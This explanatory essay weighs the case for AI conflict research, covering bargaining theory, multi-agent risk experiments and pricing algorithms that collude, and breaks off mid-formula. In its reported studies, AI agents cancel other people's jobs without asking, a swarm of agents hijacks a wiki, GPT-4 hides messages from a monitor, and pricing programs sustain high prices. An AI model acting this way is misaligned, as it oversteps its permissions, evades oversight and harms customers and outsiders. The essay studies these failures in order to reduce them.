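# Justifying research on AI conflict without suffering-focused ethics

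## AI conflict research and the suffering-focused case for it

AI conflict research studies why AI systems, or people acting through them, end up in costly conflict, and how to design or govern the systems so that they do not. Conflict here means an outcome between parties with different goals that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Most wars fit this description, since the two sides could in principle have agreed to the eventual peace terms without losing lives and money in the fighting. Many strikes and lawsuits fit it too, as do threats carried out after the victim refuses to pay. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) use nearly the same definition for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. They call conflict costly when all the agents involved would prefer some other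 outcome. The definition excludes a victory in which the winner loses nothing. If an AI system seized power from humanity without a struggle, that would be a disaster, but no alternative would have been better for both sides, so preventing it falls to other parts of AI safety research.

Research on AI conflict draws on game theory, the study of war in international relations, and machine learning. Much of the early work came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small charity with unusual motives. On its *About us* page, the Center describes its primary ethical focus as reducing involuntary suffering, including that of animals and of artificial minds that may exist in the future. It began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, an organisation devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good, and became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. The Center studies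 conflict between AI systems because of its moral view and a prediction about where the worst suffering might come from.

### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness or ensuring that humanity continues. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) surveys several reasons people hold such views. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they focus on the most miserable lives. Others think it is important to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people. They see little reason to bring about a future with trillions of happy inhabitants, but still think one with trillions of miserable inhabitants would be terrible. Some believe that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering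 as intense as torture. In Epicurean and Buddhist thought, happiness may simply be the absence of suffering, so pleasure is valuable only because it displaces craving and pain. The Center's formulation is comparatively mild: extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness".

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Sotala and Gloor compare it with all the suffering on Earth so far. Suffering could reach this scale because the future could be so large: they cite estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If a tiny fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their total suffering would far exceed that of every past atrocity. The Center later changed its definition to require that the suffering be significant relative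 to the suffering one should expect in the future, rather than relative to past suffering. Under the older definition, a civilisation spread over many planets, each about as unhappy as today's Earth, would qualify simply because of its size.

Astronomical suffering is worth avoiding under almost every moral theory, but the theories differ on what to give up to avoid it. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, might accept astronomical suffering if it came with even more happiness, and would refuse only if unhappy lives outnumbered happy ones over the whole future. Under many suffering-focused views, that tradeoff is unacceptable. The two sides can therefore disagree about a measure that makes extinction less likely but astronomical suffering more likely. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for work that reduces one danger without increasing the other, so that both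 sides can support it. Research on AI conflict is a natural candidate for such work.

### The 2020 agenda

Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is the fullest early statement of that research. Clifton, who later became the Center's director, wrote it as the Center's research agenda. It addresses cooperation failures among actors who have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton's term "cooperation failures" includes destructive conflict, coercion and long-running social dilemmas, where everyone would gain if everyone cooperated but each has an incentive not to. The actors could be independent machines or people assisted by narrow but powerful AI tools.

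Part of the agenda concerns strategy and governance. A single dominant AI system would have no rival to fight, but Clifton notes that international relations scholars have found no simple rule that concentrated power makes conflict between states less likely. Clifton also proposes case studies of nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets to learn what makes some targets more vulnerable to threats than others.

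A larger part deals with credibility and bargaining. Clifton builds on a 2004 result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that can read the other player's program. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else, because any change to the code makes the other program defect. AI systems might be able to inspect one another's intentions in this way, which people cannot do, and could then make promises that human negotiators cannot.

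The agenda also proposes experiments with current AI architectures, mainly programs that learn by trial and error to play social dilemmas against each other. Clifton argues that some features of today's methods may persist in transformative AI, and that the experiments would lay useful groundwork even if those features do not.

The most abstract part is about decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. Clifton uses an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without consulting anyone. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen $2, while answering D gives oneself $5. A participant who considers only what their answer will cause should choose D. But if all twenty reason alike, each can treat their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose, and everyone gets $38 if all answer C but only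 $5 if all answer D. The decision theory an AI system follows could affect whether it cooperates, and Clifton points to examples in which agents with certain decision theories are also open to blackmail.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes this document as influential on the Center's current priorities. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports work on bargaining between AI systems and experiments on malicious personalities in language models. In the *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center's staff still present reducing conflict between powerful AI systems as a way to reduce s-risks.

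### Why threats are the central worry

An AI system that was indifferent to people might kill them or take their resources, but it would have little reason to make them suffer. A threat, however, works by endangering what its target cares about, so someone who wants to pressure an agent that cares about suffering has a reason to threaten to cause it. Clifton distinguishes threats against an AI delegate's resources from threats against the deepest values of the people it represents, and thinks the latter might be much worse.

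A small game from the agenda shows when such threats would be carried out. If a threatener makes a demand and the target gives in, the target loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Without a threat, both get 0. Once the target has refused, the threatener would lose 2 and achieve nothing by carrying out the threat, so a threatener still free to choose will back down. The target can foresee this and refuse, so the threat is not worth making.

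This reassuring result depends on the threatener being free to back down. A reputation for following through can remove that freedom, and so can temperament. In experiments, for example, people routinely reject an insultingly small share of a sum of money, even though rejecting it leaves them with nothing. A device that binds the threatener in advance removes the freedom altogether. The target can also bind itself by committing never to give in. If each side commits before learning what the other has done, the threatener carries out the threat and both lose.

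Advanced AI could make it much easier for an agent to bind itself to a course of action. A system might rewrite its own goals, build a successor with fixed instructions, or open its code to inspection so that the other side has to believe it. Human societies limit some commitments of this kind, and the law does not usually let an extortionist arrange to go to prison for failing to carry out a threat. Clifton also expects that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the parties' capabilities. The agenda warns that a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective instead of rarer.

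### Why rational parties fight

Threats are one case of a wider puzzle that scholars of war have studied for decades. Fighting wastes resources, so capable parties ought to find a settlement that avoids the waste. Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each would lose resources worth 20 by fighting. Each then expects a net gain of 30 from fighting (50 minus 20), so any split that gives each side at least 30 is at least as good for both. The acceptable splits run from 30 for A and 70 for B to 70 for A and 30 for B. This range of 40 equals the total that the fight would destroy.

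Clifton, following the political scientist Robert Powell, argues that parties could settle a dispute over a prize that cannot be split by holding a lottery. If both trust a simulator that gives each side an even chance, they can let one run of it decide who takes the whole prize. Each then expects 50 instead of 30. Something else must therefore prevent a peaceful settlement, and the Center on Long-Term Risk published Clifton's list of five such obstacles in an overview of its work in 2021.

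Private information is first on the list. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, suppose B is either weak, with a 20% chance of winning a fight, or strong, with an 80% chance, and only B knows which. Fighting costs B 20, so a weak B expects 0 from it and a strong B expects 60. A makes a single offer, and B accepts if it is at least as good as fighting.

| A's offer | If B is weak | If B is strong |
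|---|---|---|
| 60 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | B accepts, A keeps 40 |
| Nothing | B gives way, A gets 100 | B fights, A expects 20 − 20 = 0 |

Offering 60 guarantees A 40. Offering nothing gives A an expected 100 times the probability that B is weak, so A gambles whenever that probability exceeds 40%. If A thinks the two cases are equally likely, it expects 50 from the gamble, and a fight follows half the time. In that fight A expects 0 and B expects 60, although both would have done better with a split of 30 and 70. The fight happens even though neither party has made a mistake. B cannot prevent it by announcing its strength, because a weak B could gain 60 by making the same announcement. Higher costs make A more cautious. If a fight cost each side 40, a strong B would settle for 40, A could keep 60 for certain, and A would gamble only if the chance that B is weak exceeded two thirds. Clifton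 reports a similar general theorem by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, in whose model a settlement that always avoids war exists only if war is costly enough. More destructive weapons may therefore make fights rarer while making each one worse.

Sometimes both sides know everything relevant and still cannot rely on a deal. In a commitment problem, an agreement would benefit both sides, but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it. In a discussion of the agenda's online version from the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton gave the example of a state that attacks while it is still strong because it expects to lose power.

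Agreements can break down when one party misreads another's action, even if nobody has violated them. Parties often keep the peace by threatening to punish any breach, and a party that mistakes a harmless act for a breach will punish an innocent partner. Clifton's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a false warning of an American missile launch and judged it an error. The harm from a mistake depends on the rule for punishment. Permanent punishment deters cheating very well when every action is visible, but when observation is imperfect, a single false alarm ends cooperation for good.

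The usual model of incompatible commitments, the danger in the earlier threat game, is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a version for AI in which two systems each build a successor that will demand 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands before either discovers that they add up to 120%.

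The Center on Long-Term Risk has produced a mild form of this failure experimentally. Its researchers trained pairs of programs with LOLA, a method that accounts for how the other player learns, and then matched programs from separate training runs, as might happen when rival companies' products interact. These new pairs cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But in a repeated game modelled on two friends who want to attend a concert together and disagree about whether to hear Bach or Stravinsky, they often reached outcomes that were worse for both programs than other available outcomes. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, whereas the concert game has two, and separately trained programs had settled on different ones. These are toy games, and the experiment shows only that learning to cooperate in one setting does not guarantee cooperation in another.

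Clifton's last cause is that an agent may have no interest in finding a mutually beneficial agreement, or may want to harm others as an end in itself, a preference known as spite. Such an agent might not regard the fight as a loss, so this case does not fit neatly under the definition of conflict given above, though the fight would still harm the people who live through it.

Better technology would remove some of these causes. If B could prove its strength by disclosing its code, it would do so when strong, so silence would reveal that it was weak. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's introduction to a 2022 series of posts, accepts that sufficient ability to commit and to disclose would prevent some conflicts. It adds that early competition may make the necessary tools too risky to adopt, that computers may be limited in what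 they can verify about each other, and that neither ability removes a preference for conflict or guarantees that the parties will settle on the same deal.

Only the taste for conflict is plainly a defect in an AI system's goals. Clifton argues that the other causes could lead to catastrophe even between systems that faithfully serve their owners, just as they have led to wars between governments that served their own peoples. This is the main reason to treat AI conflict as a separate subject. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what the people in charge of it want, but this does not by itself stop two such systems from fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) develops this point.

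### How far the case reaches beyond suffering-focused ethics

None of these causes depends on a theory of ethics, and Clifton's 2021 overview was partly an appeal to people with other priorities. Its readers were mainly longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is among the most important things anyone can do. Clifton argued that conflict between AI systems should concern even longtermists who give no weight to suffering, because it could wipe out humanity directly, make other catastrophes more likely, or waste so much that civilisation achieved far less than it could have. But Clifton conceded that the work is "more clearly important by downside-focused lights than on more mainstream longtermist views". "Downside-focused" is the Center's term for views that put preventing bad outcomes first.

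The concession is understandable, since extreme suffering on a vast scale probably requires an agent with a reason to cause it, and conflict is one of the few plausible sources of such a reason. Someone who fears extinction has many other things to worry about, including uncontrolled AI systems and engineered diseases, and these compete with AI conflict for money and researchers. The appeal to other longtermists also depended on catastrophic conflict being likely enough to matter, which Clifton assumed for the rest of the overview without trying to establish it. Clifton thought such conflict was more likely than many longtermists supposed, but acknowledged that "some very smart people disagree". Clifton gave readers who doubt this premise reasons to think conflict would be bad, but little reason to expect it.

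Tobias Baumann helped develop surrogate goals, which are harmless extra goals that an agent adopts to draw threats away from what its owner values. The year before, he had argued more confidently in *Common ground for longtermists* (Baumann, 2020) that destructive large-scale conflict is a serious danger on any plausible longtermist view, because it makes s-risks more likely, raises the risk of extinction or collapse, and generally leaves the world in a worse state. People who want to reduce suffering and people who want humanity to flourish therefore share an interest in avoiding such conflict and in getting better at solving coordination problems.

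This seems right as a claim about goals, but it is weaker as an argument for a research programme. The conflict that Baumann names is war between great powers, and someone who wants to prevent that might reasonably fund diplomacy or arms control before research on how machines bargain. The common ground is also limited to people who already give great weight to the distant future. A financial regulator, or an engineer who tests AI agents before their release, may have no opinion about the distant future and still have to deal with automated systems whose interactions harm people.

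The question of justification therefore has two parts. The first is whether people who do not put suffering first have another good reason to support research on AI conflict, such as the harm that interacting automated systems already do or the danger that AI will cause a war between great powers. The second is whether that reason supports the research Clifton proposed, on threats, commitments and bargaining between advanced systems, or different research with the same name.

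## The case from present harms in mainstream AI safety

The most widely accepted argument for studying failures between AI systems starts from how companies build AI agents, and does not depend on any view about suffering or the distant future. AI agents are language models connected to tools so that they can plan a task, act, and adjust to the result. Developers test agents one at a time, but more and more agents work alongside others, often on behalf of different people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sets out the argument at length. Its publisher, the Cooperative AI Foundation, is a charity that supports cooperative AI, which is research on making AI systems and the people who use them better at reaching outcomes that benefit all parties. The paper's 44 authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many universities. Clifton, the third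 author, has therefore helped make the case both with and without suffering-focused premises.

### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to interact more often because an agent that acts independently and adapts has an advantage over one that waits for a person. In early 2025, groups of agents were already trading assets worth millions of dollars and recommending actions to military commanders. Most safety research still focused on single systems, partly because groups of agents were rare and partly because nobody had solved even the simpler problem of making one advanced system safe.

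Hammond and colleagues, like Clifton, argue that aligning every agent with its own user would not be enough. For example, an AI assistant could do exactly what its owner wants by reserving a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that the owner can choose later and cancel the rest. If everyone has such an assistant, the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody means to keep, and diners in general are worse off than before.

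Similar trouble can arise inside one organisation. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe a company whose support, retention and billing agents may each compensate an unhappy customer up to a fixed limit. Every payment stays within the issuing agent's limit, but together the payments exceed the company's cap, so testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

Capable agents will not necessarily negotiate their way out of such problems. Hammond and colleagues accept that AI systems could help settle disputes by searching for compromises, monitoring agreements or mediating. But they point out that the selfish incentives behind a dispute also give each side a reason to use AI to get ahead, which could make conflicts faster and larger.

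In February 2025, the case from present harms was largely a forecast supported by laboratory experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation conceded in *New Report*, a web page announcing the work, that most of these dynamics had "not yet emerged". Only three of the thirteen case studies in the full document are historical: German petrol stations whose pricing programs raised margins, the American stock market's flash crash of 2010, and automated military systems such as the Soviet Union's Dead Hand. The other ten are experiments.

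### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether other people want them to cooperate. They call a failure to cooperate miscoordination if the agents share a goal and conflict if their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation where it is unwanted, such as between competing sellers in a market. Agents with completely opposed goals have no opportunity to cooperate that they could miss, because each can gain only at the other's expense.

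Hammond and colleagues demonstrate miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one copy to follow the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which could get worse as capabilities improve because the agents' goals would still differ from the outcome that others want.

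The term "conflict" is very broad and covers any outcome between agents with different goals that could be better for one without being worse for another. This definition is slightly looser than the one used so far, under which every party loses. It includes wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake, where each boat gains by taking more and everyone ends up with fewer fish.

The list also includes coercion and extortion. Someone might use AI surveillance to gather private information and threaten to reveal it, or hack a rival's AI system to cut off its resources. Clifton's concern about commitment applies to everyday extortion too, since ransomware works better if the victim can trust the hacker to restore the files after payment. Banks and police forces have reasons to want less blackmail that don't depend on suffering-focused ethics. However, the evidence is thin, since none of the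 thirteen case studies shows an AI agent extorting anyone.

Collusion matters beyond pricing because many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe rely on one system to check another. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4 slipped hidden messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5.

Seven risk factors can produce these failures largely regardless of what the agents want. Private information, for instance, can cause a team to fail or rivals to fight. The examples below all come from Hammond and colleagues.

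| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not | A program trained to trade for profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders |
| Network effects: small changes or errors spread through connected agents | GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles again and again, and the share of factual questions it could answer from them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite |
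| Selection pressures: training and competition favour harmful traits | When agents could inherit successful strategies from earlier generations, Anthropic's Claude kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, while Google's Gemini often fell below 60% |
| Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to each other create feedback loops | Two pricing bots on Amazon adjusted to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
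| Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or use commitments to threaten | The Soviet Union built Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch even with its leaders out of action |
| Emergent agency: a group has abilities or goals that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting how molecules behave and making chemicals might together design a dangerous compound (a hypothetical case) |
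| Multi-agent security: groups open new routes for attack | A strong model with safeguards and a weak model without them together wrote vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, against less than 3% for either alone |

Private information and commitment were also on Clifton's list of reasons why rational parties fight. Most of the other factors have little to do with bargaining. For example, an article losing its facts through repeated rewriting is a quality control problem that can happen without any dispute.

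### Agents with different interests

Experiments with groups of language models have multiplied since 2024. In an early one, GovSim, Piatti and colleagues had groups of agents share a lake to fish, a pasture to graze or a limit on industrial pollution. According to Hammond and colleagues, even the best of the 15 models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of cases, and in the rest the agents used it until it collapsed. Those models are now several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

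*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes how groups of nine agents can also mismanage a shared resource by using too little of it. In one test, a group completed all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents sent requests to option A and at least two to option B. The researchers compared groups in which all nine agents saw the same arbitrary number with groups in which each agent saw a different one. Different numbers hardly changed the overall demand for A, at 158 of 216 requests compared with 160, but they changed how the choices were spread across groups, and nine of the 24 groups then had a mixture that finished every job. These agents needed some reason to behave differently from one another rather than more restraint.

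Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 newer models on a much wider range of dilemmas. They started with the 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from published frameworks. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to pick out 604 entries that involve strategic choices by several actors, and to turn these into stories based on games in which two players each choose between two actions. Of these stories, 1,535 passed a check for realism and correct structure. In one, a Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

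On average, the models chose the action with the best combined outcome for the two players 61% of the time. They did so 80% of the time in games where the players only need to match each other's choice, but only 47% of the time in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the game where two friends disagree about which concert to attend. They scored 57% in the Stag Hunt, where cooperation is best for both players but leaves anyone who tries it alone worse off.

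Models varied widely around these averages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o scored 76% over all the games, and the later GPT-5.2 scored 63%. Changes to the games, such as adding a mediator, improved results by up to 31%.

A model may fail this test without being faulty. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always gives the individual player a higher payoff, so a model that tells the minister to accelerate may be serving the minister's interests. If both sides receive such advice, the result can still be an arms race, which supports the claim that aligning a model with its own user is not enough. But the score counts only the two players' payoffs, so two firms that agreed to overcharge their customers could get a perfect score. The models also answered a single written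 question, with no chance to build trust or retaliate.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested scenarios closer to everyday use. In its 77 scenarios, several people's requests compete for something limited. It compared a team of agents, one for each person, with a single coordinator serving everyone. The team did worse in all four settings, even when its agents could message each other.

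In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, compared with 64% for a coordinator running the same model and 7% for teams that could not communicate. Many agents in larger teams never did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher.

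The second setting was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's appointment. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol found an urgent slot and rebooked the displaced patient in 57% of cases, compared with 93% for the coordinator. In the third, personal assistants placed group orders and bookings in which one person had made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams. In the teams, the message containing the request almost always went to the agent responsible for the order or booking, but that agent had the message in view when it placed the order or booking in only 47–67% of cases. In the fourth, programmers were waiting to merge their code before a deadline, and the gap between coordinators and teams was smaller, at about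 11 to 15 percentage points.

These are plausible harms from ordinary products, and they occur with recent models. It is less certain that they count as conflict. Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured the total value that the group obtained, and a low total does not show that everyone lost. A researcher whose unimportant job ran first may have benefited from the disorder. Some of the failures also had little to do with competing interests, since an agent that places an order before reading its messages would cause trouble even if everyone involved wanted the same outcome.

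### Agents with a shared goal

If miscoordination faded with capability, as Hammond and colleagues expected, the part of the case about agents on the same side would soon matter much less. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) provide a check on this expectation in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked either a single agent or a team of one project manager and eight programmers to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and worked for the same client.

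The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so catching 27 cases with no false alarms would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money, and Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as their standard.

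With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6, which are less capable. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to trade misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap and the other models had mostly smaller ones. More capable models were not consistently better at working together, and a good result on one task did not predict a good result on another.

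Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but less of it on the news task. Reviews and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

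The study's evidence is narrow because every model came from Anthropic. It also shows that the harm depends heavily on how people set up a team. It is usually good for an AI agent to stay within its assigned task, and here each programmer had received one piece of a larger job. A company could avoid much of the harm by writing better job descriptions.

Serious incidents have also happened outside the laboratory. Paliskara and colleagues cite one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki. They attribute this kind of misbehaviour to agents that shared the goal of solving a security task. The incidents are good evidence that groups of agents need watching, but not that agents come into conflict with each other, because the harm fell on outsiders.

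### How far the framing has spread

Multi-agent risk is now a standard entry in surveys of AI danger. The MIT repository gives it its own category (7.6). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a long guide written for the Australian government, presents it as part of the scientific consensus. The guide cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries support. According to the guide, the report's second edition greatly expanded its discussion of AI agents and found that people have fewer chances to step in when agents fail and that interactions between agents add further risks.

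Multi-agent risk is one of the repository's 24 kinds of risk, but that does not make it a high priority. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the 24 kinds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. Multi-agent risk was not among the five rated most severe for 2025 to 2030, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information.

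The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical countermeasures in place. Because the figure applies to all 24, it supports research on multi-agent risks no more than research on the others. The threshold for a catastrophe was also fairly low, since either a financial loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths was enough.

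The ranking is also hard to interpret. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between AI developers or states, tied for the highest severity score, at 3.49 out of 5. Such a race is a conflict in the broad sense that Hammond and colleagues use, but it is between companies or governments, not their software. The list also treats risks as separate items, although interaction between agents often causes harm by making another risk worse. If two models together write malicious code, an expert could reasonably classify the result under cyberattacks. Multi-agent risk could therefore rank in the middle and still contribute to several of the risks above it.

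### One category, different remedies

The category is broad enough that a hospital manager, a competition regulator and a general can each find a familiar problem in it, which helps attract allies. They might not want the same research, however, because a remedy for one failure can make another worse. Agents that miscoordinate often need to communicate better, but better communication can also help agents collude, and one proposed remedy for collusion is to reword their messages so that any hidden content is lost. Hammond and colleagues make a similar point about commitment, which can secure a bargain or back up a threat.

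Even among the everyday cases, no remedy worked everywhere. Adding a team lead raised the scores of the researchers sharing a computing budget, and in the smaller teams a lead told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator. With the group orders and bookings, letting only a lead check out was hardly better than running the failed cases again, but blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed cases with Opus 5. In the clinic, explicit instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's score. Being able to send messages made the Opus 5 teams in the clinic perform worse.

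In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to taxonomies, that naming a failure does not show which rules of interaction produce it or which change would stop it. They propose building small groups of agents and varying one feature at a time, such as who can see whose output, whether agents act in turn, and what they remember. The test with shared and distinct numbers was an experiment of this kind, and it led to an easy fix that the word "miscoordination" would not have suggested.

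A broad category can still be useful if its members share causes or methods. Doctors study infection as a subject even though different infections need different drugs. Similarly, the same simulated market or office can reveal both collusion and conflict, and a system of identities for AI agents would help people trace attacks and build reputations for honest dealing. The strongest conclusion the whole category supports is that developers should test agents in groups as well as alone, whether the failures turn out to be conflicts, accidents or plots.

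The conclusion supports little of the research that Clifton proposed. Reid and colleagues show why by sorting systems by who controls them. A single organisation can impose any remedy on its own agents. Several organisations on a shared platform must agree on rules, and on the open internet there may be no authority to apply them. Most of the remedies that have worked in experiments are for systems run by a single organisation or assume that somebody can set the rules for everyone. A hospital alarmed by missed sepsis cases has good reason to pay for research on safety leads, but two rival companies would be unlikely to accept the same lead, and two hostile states would be even less likely to.

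## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Rival companies are unlikely to put their AI agents under a common lead, but the agents may cooperate anyway. When competing firms let software set their prices, the programs can end up charging more than competition would allow, without being told to and without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion. Each seller keeps its price high because of how it expects the others to react to a cut, without any explicit agreement. Ordinary customers lose money as a result, so people can recognise the harm whatever they think about suffering or the distant future.

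### How a high price can last without an agreement

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost 1.00 per unit to make, and both set a new price every day. At the competitive price, neither firm can earn more that day by changing only its own price. The joint-profit price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. It is higher because when raising the price of one product sends customers to the other, the owner still gets their business.

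Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a market of this kind that later researchers have adopted as a standard test. With 100 potential customers, its formula for demand gives these daily profits:

| Prices | Daily profit |
|---|---|
| Both firms charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 each |
| Both firms charge the joint-profit price, 1.92 | 33.7 each |
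| One firm charges 1.92 and the other cuts to 1.66 | 20.1 for the first, 41.2 for the one that cuts |

If the firms met only once, neither would keep the high price, since each could gain 7.5 by undercutting the other. But they meet every day, so each can make tomorrow's price depend on what the other does today. Under the simplest such rule, the grim trigger, each firm charges 1.92 as long as both have always done so, and charges 1.47 forever after any cut. A firm that undercuts therefore gains 7.5 once but loses 11.4 (33.7 minus 22.3) on every later day.

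Whether the cut pays depends on how much the firm values later profits. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit tomorrow. A loss of 11.4 on every later day is worth 11.4 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) today, and the sum in brackets equals δ/(1 − δ). The high price is stable if

one-off gain ≤ daily loss × δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ gain/(gain + loss).

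Here the threshold is 7.5/(7.5 + 11.4), or about 0.40, which matches the figure Calvano and colleagues give. With δ at 0.3, the future losses are worth only 4.9, less than the 7.5 gained by undercutting, so the firm undercuts. With δ at 0.95, they are worth about 217, so a sensible firm would not undercut.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the condition to firms that cannot always see each other's prices. If the rival notices a cut only some of the time, the expected loss shrinks in proportion. In the example, the threshold rises to 0.57 if the rival notices half of all cuts, and to 0.87 if it notices a tenth. Extra sellers also make undercutting more tempting, because the firm that cuts can take customers from all of them. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) calculates that in the same market with four sellers, a firm that cuts to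 1.50 raises its profit from 20 to 34, compared with 8 under competition. That cut alone raises the threshold to 0.54.

The condition shows that a high price can last, but charging the competitive price every day is stable too. It does not explain how sellers who never talk would reach the high price, so researchers have had to run experiments to find out whether pricing programs reach it.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

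Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple method by which a program learns from the results of its own choices. The program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a situation and a price. In the main experiment, the situation was the pair of prices that the two firms had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices there were 225 situations, so the table had 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the total future profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well from then on. After every period the program updates one entry:

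new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit this period + 0.95 × best entry in the new situation).

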